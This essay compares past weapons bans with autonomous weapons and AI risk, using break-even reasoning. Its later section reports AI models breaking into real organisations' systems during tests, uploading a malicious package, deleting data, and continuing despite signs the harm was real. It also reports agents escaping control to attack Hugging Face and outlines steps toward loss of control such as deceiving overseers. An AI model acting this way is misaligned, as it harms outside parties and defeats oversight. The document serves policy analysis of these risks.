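The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the laser protocol is a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons, and several differences between the two kinds of weapon support her view. A blinding laser is a device built for one narrow purpose, whereas autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to missiles, ships, mines and drones. American warships have carried the Phalanx since 1980, a gun that in automatic mode detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for a person. Israel sells the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. A ban on all weapons that select and attack their own targets could cover both, although few campaigners are much concerned about a gun that shoots down missiles.

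The laser protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. That test works less well for autonomous weapons, because their makers design them to hit lawful targets, as makers of other weapons do. Opponents object to how autonomous weapons choose those targets. A drone may need a person's approval for every strike until a software update removes that requirement.

The injury is different too. Campaigners could argue that permanently blinding a soldier was cruel, but an autonomous drone kills with ordinary explosives. The rule against unnecessary suffering therefore gives them little help, and they have to object to the decision to attack rather than to the wound.

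Armed forces also value autonomy much more than they valued blinding. In 1995 the Pentagon found no military need to blind enemy soldiers. In Ukraine, however, jamming regularly cuts drones off from their operators, and software that can follow a target without a radio link may determine whether an attack succeeds. Autonomous defences can also react to a missile or a swarm of drones faster than a person can. A government that gave up autonomy might therefore lose battles if its rival cheated, a risk that was small with blinding lasers.

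Campaigners have partly addressed the problem of definition by narrowing their demands. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest. A ban on machines that attack people would be closer to the laser protocol and would not cover missile defences. It would still be difficult to apply to a system that attacks vehicles, because vehicles carry people.

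### The 2026 review conference

According to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called in October 2026 for negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin under a strict mandate. Ireland led the group, which wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and report a draft protocol that year. The ICRC also appealed for rules in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). The United States largely preferred to let each country set its own controls in line with existing law. Britain did not join the Irish-led group.

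The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland had jointly proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia maintained that existing law covered the technology, and the United States favoured voluntary norms. Any one of the 128 parties could block a decision.

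Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting closely. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support at the start of the week. By Thursday evening delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Over Friday night the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

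At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation had said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The final mandate asks the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

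The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The expert group will spend the next two years drafting provisions, but Russia and the United States can still veto whatever it produces.

The consent of the leading military powers helped the laser ban succeed, and it was the most obvious condition missing for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Only 25 countries had backed a laser protocol early in 1995, so a shortage of supporters was not the problem. The United States dropped its opposition to the protocol later that year, after deciding that its forces could do without blinding weapons. Russia and the United States have no such reason to change their minds about autonomy, because they expect it to be useful. Better definitions might make a treaty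 easier to write, but they would not make autonomy less useful to those militaries.

Governments also disagree about whether machines will kill more civilians or fewer, and those that object in principle would want a ban either way. But these weapons can be at least partly defined, as the proposals to ban weapons that target people show, so the campaign is better placed than the Soviet one was.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could still negotiate one outside the CCW, without Russia or the United States. Other governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after disappointing talks in the CCW. Neither Russia nor the United States is a party to either treaty. But in both cases campaigners had decades of evidence that the weapons had killed and maimed civilians, which opponents of autonomous weapons do not have.

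## Was it the evidence or the low cost of restraint that decided?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can point to few victims, and the leading military powers want the weapons. Either problem could explain why there is no treaty. The earlier cases help separate these explanations, because governments accepted some bans on very little evidence and refused others when the harm was obvious.

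| Case | Mechanism demonstrated? | Consequence estimated? | Probability estimated? | Cost of restraint | Burden of proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Largely, from the design | No | No | Low; artillery shells exempt | On Russia, which offered to give up its own bullet | Ban among the signatories |
| Gas shells, 1899 | No; no tested shell existed | No | No | Seemed low; no army had the shells | On supporters, in Mahan's view | Ban, without the United States |
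| Biological weapons, 1972 | Partly, in trials and by Japan | Yes, for particular scenarios | No | Low for the United States, which had already renounced them | On supporters | Treaty |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Disputed | Yes, with wide disagreement | No | High for those who wanted to defend the country | On supporters of limits; reversed for new technologies | Treaty until 2002 |
| Environmental warfare, 1976 | Rainmaking only, with unclear results | No | No | Very low; small-scale rainmaking stayed legal | On supporters of a wider ban | Treaty |
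| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes, in accidents | Yes, for unprotected soldiers | No | Low; range-finders exempt | Formally on supporters; in practice on the United States by early 1995 | Protocol |
| Unspecified new weapons, 1975 onwards | No, for most examples | No | No | Impossible to judge | On the Soviet Union, which tried to shift it | Non-binding resolutions |
| Autonomous weapons, 2014 onwards | Partly | No agreed figure | No | High for the leading military powers | On supporters | No treaty by November 2026 |

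Nobody estimated a probability in any of the eight cases, so the lack of one can't explain why some proposals succeeded and others failed. The burden of proof doesn't explain much either, because it usually lay on whoever wanted the ban. The cases differ mainly in how well people understood the harm and in what states would give up by accepting the ban. Eight cases are too few to establish a general explanation, though a single counterexample could refute one.

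### Was grave and plausible harm enough?

President Nixon warned of global epidemics, and the campaigners against lasers warned of field hospitals full of blinded soldiers. Such warnings were not enough on their own, or nuclear weapons should have been the easiest to ban, since everyone knows what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, finds them the most resistant to regulation of any weapon. When governments updated the law of war in the 1970s, the nuclear powers and several of their allies declared that the new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using them would generally break the law of war, but it did not definitively conclude whether using them would always be illegal. Other states adopted a treaty banning them in 2017, but no nuclear-armed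 state has joined it.

The nuclear powers believe that their weapons deter attack and that they would be less safe without them. They have given this expected loss of safety more weight than the evidence of harm, which is far better than anyone had against laser weapons.

Environmental warfare is a difficult case for the opposite reason. Governments signed a treaty on it although they could not say how most of the weapons would work, so the harm did not have to be very plausible either. They still seem to have needed some kind of mechanism, since the Soviet proposal to ban weapons based on undiscovered principles failed.

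### Did states give up only what they did not want?

*Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928), a study of the law of air warfare, took a much more cynical view of weapons bans. Royse concluded from the two Hague conferences that governments restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". The delegates had banned bombing from balloons that nobody could steer, but had left high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes alone. They readily agreed on rules for the care of the wounded, which helped every army and put none at a disadvantage. The only other limit Royse recognised was "social sanction", meaning the minimum standards of the time, such as the revulsion against skinning prisoners alive. He doubted that this would protect cities from bombers, and in the Second World War it did not.

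Watts also thinks that effectiveness may matter most, but he adds five other factors:

- whether the weapon is new
- how widely armies have deployed it
- whether doctors can treat the wounds by their usual methods
- whether it threatens to upset the existing military order
- how bad its public reputation is

States agreed in 1980 to ban weapons that wound with fragments invisible to X-rays. Surgeons could not find the fragments, and few armies had much use for the weapons.

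Both accounts are hard to test against the cases that inspired them. A weapon may look ineffective afterwards because a ban stopped anyone from developing it. Watts accepts that his factors can conflict and that a patient campaign can succeed against even an effective, widely deployed weapon, as happened with landmines in many countries. His list can therefore fit almost any result.

A better test is to look at cases where the evidence of harm was much the same but some countries had more to lose from a ban. Royse describes one from 1856, when a conference in Paris abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. Everyone knew equally well what privateers did, but Britain and France, which had large navies, condemned the practice as barbarous. The United States had a small navy and counted on privateers in wartime, so it refused to sign unless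 the other powers agreed to leave all private property at sea alone.

The ban on bombing from balloons is a similar case, except that what governments gave up by accepting it changed over time. According to *International Law and Totalitarian War*, a wartime article in an American law journal, governments could agree on the ban in 1907 because the weapon still seemed unimportant, but could not agree on new rules after the First World War. This makes agreement in 1907 sound easier than it was, since France, Germany and Russia voted against renewing the ban. Better airships had made the bombing of towns more likely, which should have strengthened the case for the ban, but support among the great powers fell.

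The unratified air warfare rules of 1923 would have allowed even the explosive bullet, the subject of the first ban, after it had proved useful against aircraft.

Missile defences are the exception. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted them, yet Washington and Moscow agreed to strict limits, partly because each government wanted to limit the other's defences. Royse's argument could still explain part of the decision, since Congress was unlikely to pay for a nationwide defence and nobody knew whether it would work.

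Suppose a defence is worth 10 to the country that has it and takes 15 from its rival's security. If both countries build one, each is 5 worse off than if neither had. A mutual ban is then good for both, although each gives up something it wanted. A more careful claim in Royse's foreword allows for this. He wrote that no power had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon "to the disadvantage of the Power possessing the weapon".

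An effective weapon is hard to give up, but it also does more harm in an enemy's hands. The easiest weapons to ban are therefore those that hurt the victim much more than they help the user. The 1868 rule against unnecessary suffering rests on a similar comparison for individual soldiers. Blinding lasers fit that rule well because they caused permanent injury for little military gain.

Every country whose agreement matters must also have little to lose from restraint. In the introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy tells how the American inventor Robert Fulton blew up a brig in 1805 to show British leaders what underwater bombs could do. Admiral St Vincent thought the prime minister a fool for encouraging a kind of warfare that a country in command of the seas did not want. Britain, which had the most to lose from submarines, later tried to outlaw them. Weaker navies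 had the most to gain from them, and the attempts failed.

A low cost does not guarantee agreement either, as the stalled talks on radiological weapons show.

### Did governments need a definable object?

The Soviet proposal to ban new weapons of mass destruction is the best evidence that negotiators needed a clear definition of what they were banning. It would not have required any country to scrap an existing weapon, but the United States, Britain and others refused to accept a ban whose scope was unclear. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could cover technologies that did not yet exist because it defined missile defences by their function.

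A clear definition was not enough, since nuclear weapons are easy to define. The definition did not have to be precise either. The biological weapons treaty does not list forbidden germs, and the environmental treaty has no closed list of techniques.

Governments could accept these loose definitions because they had a fair idea of what they were giving up, but they had no such idea with the Soviet proposal. The definition mattered because it limited how much they would have to give up.

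### The break-even rule

A simple calculation connects the harm, the evidence and the cost. Let L be the loss a government fears, p the probability of that loss without a treaty, and q the probability with one. C is the cost of restraint. Without a treaty the expected loss is pL. With one it is qL, and the government also pays C. The treaty is worth having if qL + C is less than pL, or

(p − q)L > C

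If the treaty removes the danger completely, q is zero and the condition becomes p > C/L. The fraction C/L is the break-even probability.

Some invented figures show how much the cost matters. If L is 1,000 and C is 1, the treaty is worthwhile when the probability of the danger is above 0.1 per cent. If C is 100, the probability must be above 10 per cent. For a treaty that only halves the danger, these thresholds double to 0.2 and 20 per cent.

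Suppose that officials' estimates of the danger range from 1 to 30 per cent. If C is 1, they can sign a treaty that removes the danger even though they still disagree about its size, because even the lowest estimate is ten times the break-even probability. If C is 100, only some of the estimates favour the treaty, so the officials need better evidence. The less a treaty requires a state to give up, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it.

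Regulators call this break-even analysis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, President Obama's head of the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends it when the probabilities are unknown but the benefits fall within a known range. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and will bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. The rule should go ahead even if nobody can say which figure in that range is most likely. He concedes that the method fails when the possible outcomes run from nothing to catastrophe and nobody knows anything about their probabilities.

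Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein's earlier work, doubts that officials are good at setting the limits, because groups tend to suppress dissent and years without a disaster make one seem impossible. He points out that agencies failed to foresee that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Officials may also go wrong by considering only the most likely outcome. If there is a 95 per cent chance of losing 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 10,000, the loss will probably be small, but the expected loss is 509.5, so it would be worth paying 100 to avoid the risk.

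Nothing suggests that arms control officials did these sums, but some of them made similar comparisons in their arguments. In 1969 they spent more effort on whether biological weapons were useful to the United States than on how likely the Soviet Union was to use them, and their answer to the first question made the second less important.

Exemptions like the one for rainmaking can make a treaty easier to justify, even if they weaken it. Suppose a full ban costs 100 and prevents a harm of 1,000 if the danger is real, while a narrow ban costs 1 and prevents half that harm. The narrow ban is worth adopting if the probability of the danger is above 0.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the full ban. Above about 20 per cent, the full ban is the better choice. Mexico and the United States disagreed about the threshold in the environmental treaty for several reasons, but they could have disagreed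 for this reason alone if Mexico thought the danger was greater.

In most of the successful cases, therefore, states having little to lose mattered more than strong evidence, although some evidence was still necessary. The laser protocol is harder to judge because both factors changed in 1995, when the Pentagon gave up deliberate blinding and a Chinese company began advertising a weapon that could blind people.

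When a treaty requires a government to give up almost nothing, its signature shows only that it thought the danger was at least slight, or that it did not care enough to object.

### If the other side cheats

The rule depends on how much the treaty reduces the danger. If a rival signs and carries on as before, q equals p, the left side of the inequality is zero, and no treaty with a positive cost is worth having. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty, so American restraint did little to reduce the danger from Soviet biological weapons.

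Cheating can also increase the loss from an attack, because a country that has given up a weapon may be less able to defend itself. Suppose a treaty cuts the probability of an attack from 10 to 5 per cent but raises the loss from 1,000 to 2,000. The expected loss is 100 either way, so the treaty does not justify any sacrifice.

American officials did not expect that giving up anthrax would raise L, because they already planned to answer a germ attack with other weapons. A government that expects to need drones to defend itself against other drones cannot make the same argument for giving up drones.

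Verification can lower q by making cheating harder. It may also raise C, which was one reason the United States rejected the 2001 protocol to the biological weapons treaty.

### Does a large enough loss justify anything?

If L is unlimited, C/L is zero, and any possibility of disaster justifies any sacrifice. The Polish delegate who wanted to prevent "the slightest chance" of environmental destruction came close to this position.

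Opponents of a treaty can use this argument too, as General Wheeler did in 1969 when he argued for keeping biological weapons. If a government counts both the disaster a treaty might prevent and the disaster the treaty might cause as unlimited, it cannot use the calculation to decide what to do.

Another reply is to require that a threat be minimally plausible before the calculation begins, as West Germany proposed in the environmental talks. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, would also consider only credible threats. This test excludes fanciful threats, but someone has to decide which threats are credible.

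Most losses, however terrible, are finite. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which averages out to one death, deserves very serious attention. He thinks it makes no sense to spend huge sums on a one-in-a-billion chance unless the harm would be truly catastrophic.

Still, the break-even rule may be too strict for disasters. Sunstein compares a sure loss of $20 with a one per cent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's expected loss is only $19.80, but he says most people would rather lose the $20. People buy insurance for the same reason. A government might reasonably pay somewhat more than (p − q)L for a treaty, as long as the treaty makes a catastrophe less likely.

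### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without conclusive evidence. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and apparently first gained international recognition in 1982. By then, three of the four arms control treaties already existed, and their negotiators had worked out their own reasons for acting early.

The precautionary principle has many versions. In the fairly mild one in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This lowers the standard of evidence but doesn't specify who must provide it. The 1998 Wingspread statement, written by a group of scientists, officials and activists, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. The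 strictest versions ban an activity until its supporters can show that it is safe.

The environmental warfare treaty and the laser protocol are close to the Rio version of the precautionary principle, since governments acted without certainty and gave up little by doing so. The missile defence treaty's rule on new technologies is closer to the strict version, although lifting the ban required the rival's consent rather than proof of safety.

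Sunstein accepts the mild versions of the precautionary principle, calling them a truism that is still useful against people who demand certainty. He objects to the strict versions because, he says, they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Refusing to approve new medicines protects people from side effects but leaves others without treatment. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning. He also mentions limits on naval exercises to protect marine mammals, which might leave a navy less prepared for war.

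When Nixon decided what to do with American anthrax in 1969, strict precaution against epidemics would have required him to destroy the stocks, but strict precaution against a Soviet attack would have required him to keep them, if Wheeler was right that they were needed. Precaution seems to settle the choice only if we ignore one of the dangers.

Sunstein thinks people do this for psychological reasons. They fear losses more than they value gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and focus on how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is. The campaign against lasers probably benefited from this when it compared blinded soldiers with the gas victims of 1918. But the same habits can favour a weapon, because an enemy attack is also easy to imagine.

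We can include the dangers of restraint in the break-even rule. If a treaty creates a probability r of some other loss M, it pays when

(p − q)L > C + rM

The laser protocol kept the harm from restraint small by exempting range-finders, which help soldiers hit their targets and avoid civilians. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons say the harm from a ban would be large, because accurate machines might save civilian lives. Counting those lives makes the comparison between a ban and no ban fairer, but it adds another probability that nobody knows.

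Some philosophers and lawyers therefore look for a rule that needs no probabilities. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Gardiner's example, you must choose between a gamble that either pays you $100 or gets you shot and one that either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is the sensible choice.

The philosopher John Rawls thought the maximin rule made most sense when the chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, cares little about the extra gains from taking the risk, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. The second condition is much the same as a low cost of restraint. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but allows exceptions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

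Biological weapons came close to meeting all three of Rawls's conditions for using the maximin rule in 1969, at least for officials who thought the weapons were useless, but missile defences did not. A country without defences might lose its cities in a nuclear war, and a country that built them might provoke an arms race and lose its cities anyway. Since nuclear war was the worst outcome either way, the rule gave little help in deciding whether to build them.

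## What evidence of catastrophic AI risk could be put before negotiators now?

Warnings of catastrophe from AI usually concern one of two dangers. In the first, people misuse an AI system to do great harm, for example by making a biological weapon. In the second, called loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The evidence for the two differs, so it helps to consider each danger separately when asking the five questions asked about the weapons treaties.

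Governments already have a shared account of the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report*, which they commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute, including nominees from over 30 countries. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February and covers only evidence from before December 2025. Some of its reassuring findings are now out of date.

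### Could AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Making a biological weapon takes practical skill that few people have. The fear is that advice from an AI system could let a novice make one without that skill. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models approach or exceed expert scores on many tests that resemble parts of the work. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

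Someone with good written advice may still fail at the laboratory bench. Bengio and colleagues cite controlled studies and tests suggesting that AI helps substantially more than the internet alone, but they wanted larger studies. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for laboratory tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The group with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

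So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of December 2026, and included no trained biologists. Bengio and colleagues note that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient.

Even a precise trial result would not give negotiators a probability, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ten people try to make such a weapon over a decade and each has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, that rises to about 13 per cent. If AI also encourages twice as many people to try, it rises to about 25 per cent. A laboratory trial can measure the first effect but not the second, which depends on people's intentions. American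 officials could not measure intentions in 1969 either.

Negotiators have estimates of the consequences, since the World Health Organization's anthrax figures apply whether an attacker gets advice from an AI or a person. Better evidence on how AI could help someone make a weapon will be hard to get. A fully realistic test would mean helping people make one, and researchers who want to study AI-designed toxins already run into legal barriers and treaty obligations. Companies also withhold some test results because publishing them could help an attacker.

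Negotiators also cannot assume that the safeguards work. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against known chemical and biological weapons, according to a security blogger's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

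### Models that broke into real systems

The evidence on loss of control changed more in 2026. AI companies test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve information the tester has hidden there. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations in three such exercises. A later search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth case. One contractor had built all the exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

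In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's system but stopped after recognising that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

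Anthropic first treated these cases as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models showed "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and "recklessness", persisting with a task even when that could do harm.

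Anthropic also reported that each run involved a single copy of a model pursuing its assigned task, and that investigators found no attempt to hide anything and no aim beyond the task. The models had instructions to hack and were running without their usual safeguards, so the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But in simulated software jobs unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in about 60 per cent of runs. A newer model, Mythos 5.1, almost never did. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the problem.

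In a separate incident in July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). People first thought that one or two AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) were responsible, but outside investigators found that about 700 had attacked the company over six days (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to get past a common hacking test. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

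Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of this attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a model that researchers had trained to exploit loopholes in its tasks did in 38 per cent of runs. This is some evidence that faulty training causes such behaviour, which would make it a problem companies can reduce. The simulation was much simpler than the real incident, though, and the models may have recognised it as a test.

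### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Nobody died in these incidents, and people regained control of the systems. Bengio and colleagues argue that a true loss of control would require models that are capable enough, tend to use their capabilities harmfully, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. Several steps separate the events of 2026 from a catastrophe, and the evidence for the later steps is much weaker.

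| Step | Evidence | Shown or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Models harm outsiders although their developer did not intend it | The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents | Shown |
| A model continues despite signs that the harm is real | Mythos 5, according to Anthropic | Shown |
| Many agents cooperate without permission | The Hugging Face attack | Shown |
| A model deceives the people overseeing it or disables their monitoring | Experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe | Shown in experiments |
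| A model copies itself elsewhere and survives attempts to shut it down | One experiment in which a model copied what it took to be its own files; 2025 models failed at other necessary steps | Partly shown in experiments |
| A model pursues a lasting aim that conflicts with human interests | None found in Anthropic's incidents | Inferred |
| AI systems defeat a determined effort by companies and governments to regain control | None | Inferred |
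| Very many people die, or humanity permanently loses control of its future | None | Inferred |

The argument for the inferred steps is that the same faults would do more damage in a more capable model. If a reckless model can break into one company now, a more capable one might in a few years be able to disable a power grid or keep itself running on stolen computers. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in their training. They also judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents could not yet operate on their own for long. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

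Sceptics can answer that more capable models need not behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The company's new monitoring, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. On this view, the incidents were engineering failures that companies will learn to prevent, as other industries have done after accidents.

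The disagreement is about whether the models' abilities or people's methods of controlling them will improve faster, and the incidents alone cannot settle it. Lower rates in a simulation are also weak evidence of safety, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic is cautious about applying its results to the real world.

There is also no estimate of the consequences of an AI catastrophe comparable to the anthrax figures. The death toll from extinction is easy to state, but negotiators would also need estimates for less extreme outcomes, and there is no agreed model of those. Analysts of missile defences could at least count warheads and silos.

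### Outside judgement of a "low" risk

Anthropic publishes assessments of how dangerous its models are. The latest, *Risk Report* (2026), covers the period up to July and states its main claims in words rather than numbers. The company calls severe and pervasive misalignment that it does not know about "very unlikely", and says any resulting catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". (A misaligned model is one that tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions.) It rated the overall risk from misalignment low, up from very low in its previous report.

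Readers can understand such words quite differently. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1 to 5 per cent chance that a case arises, and "somewhat likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance that it is mitigated. If every unmitigated case ended in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be between 0.25 and 2.25 per cent, a ninefold range. These figures are only an illustration, but a government deciding how much to give up for safety might choose differently at 0.25 per cent than at 2.25 per cent.

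METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

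METR called the review "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because limited capability protects only temporarily. In November METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who thinks AI development is heading for disaster, summarises the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that AI's own contribution to AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. These speeds are hard to establish because the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant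 model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found especially informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the removal leaves negotiators relying on METR's judgement. American senators were in a similar position in 1969, when scientists with security clearances disagreed about missile defences.

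In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls the science of loss of control "nascent". She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

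METR's standard requires the developer to rule out a danger. In 1971 the committee of operations researchers similarly expected Wolfgang Panofsky to show that no Soviet tactic would succeed. Nobody can list every way a model might be misaligned, so a company could fail this test indefinitely. The demand is fairer to Anthropic than it was to Panofsky, however, because Anthropic built its models and can run experiments on them, while he could not inspect Soviet missiles.

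### Asking experts for a probability

Unlike the negotiators of the weapons treaties, governments considering AI have published probabilities of catastrophe. Most come from surveys. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was about 16 per cent because some people gave very high figures. They asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

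The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The two groups contained different people, but the gap suggests that the wording affected the answers as much as any settled opinion did. About 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and experts in building AI systems are not necessarily experts in predicting their effects.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. If a restriction were justified only when the risk exceeded 1 per cent, the two estimates would lead governments to opposite decisions.

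Both exercises took place before the incidents of 2026. Cotra writes that the incidents, together with faster progress, have persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that the risk is urgent enough to justify slowing down. This shows that some opinions have changed, but not among a representative sample.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such probabilities at all. They accept that a forecast can be justified by past frequencies, as in car insurance, or by a well-tested theory, as when astronomers predict an asteroid's path. Human extinction by AI has neither, which leaves personal judgement. They think people can trust personal judgement only where forecasters have a record, and a good record on elections doesn't show that someone can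 tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent one.

They add that the usual scoring methods barely penalise forecasters who exaggerate small risks. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On average, someone who repeatedly says 5 per cent when the true chance is 0.5 per cent scores only (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002 points, worse per forecast than someone who gives the true chance. Someone who says 50 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent scores 0.01 worse, five times as much, although the first forecaster was wrong by a factor of ten.

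Defenders of the estimates reply that a government that refuses a restriction because the evidence is weak is in effect judging the risk too improbable to justify the restriction, and that stating a figure lets others challenge that judgment. They add that the lack of a past frequency does not make an event unlikely, and that even rough estimates can show whether people disagree by a little or by a factor of a hundred.

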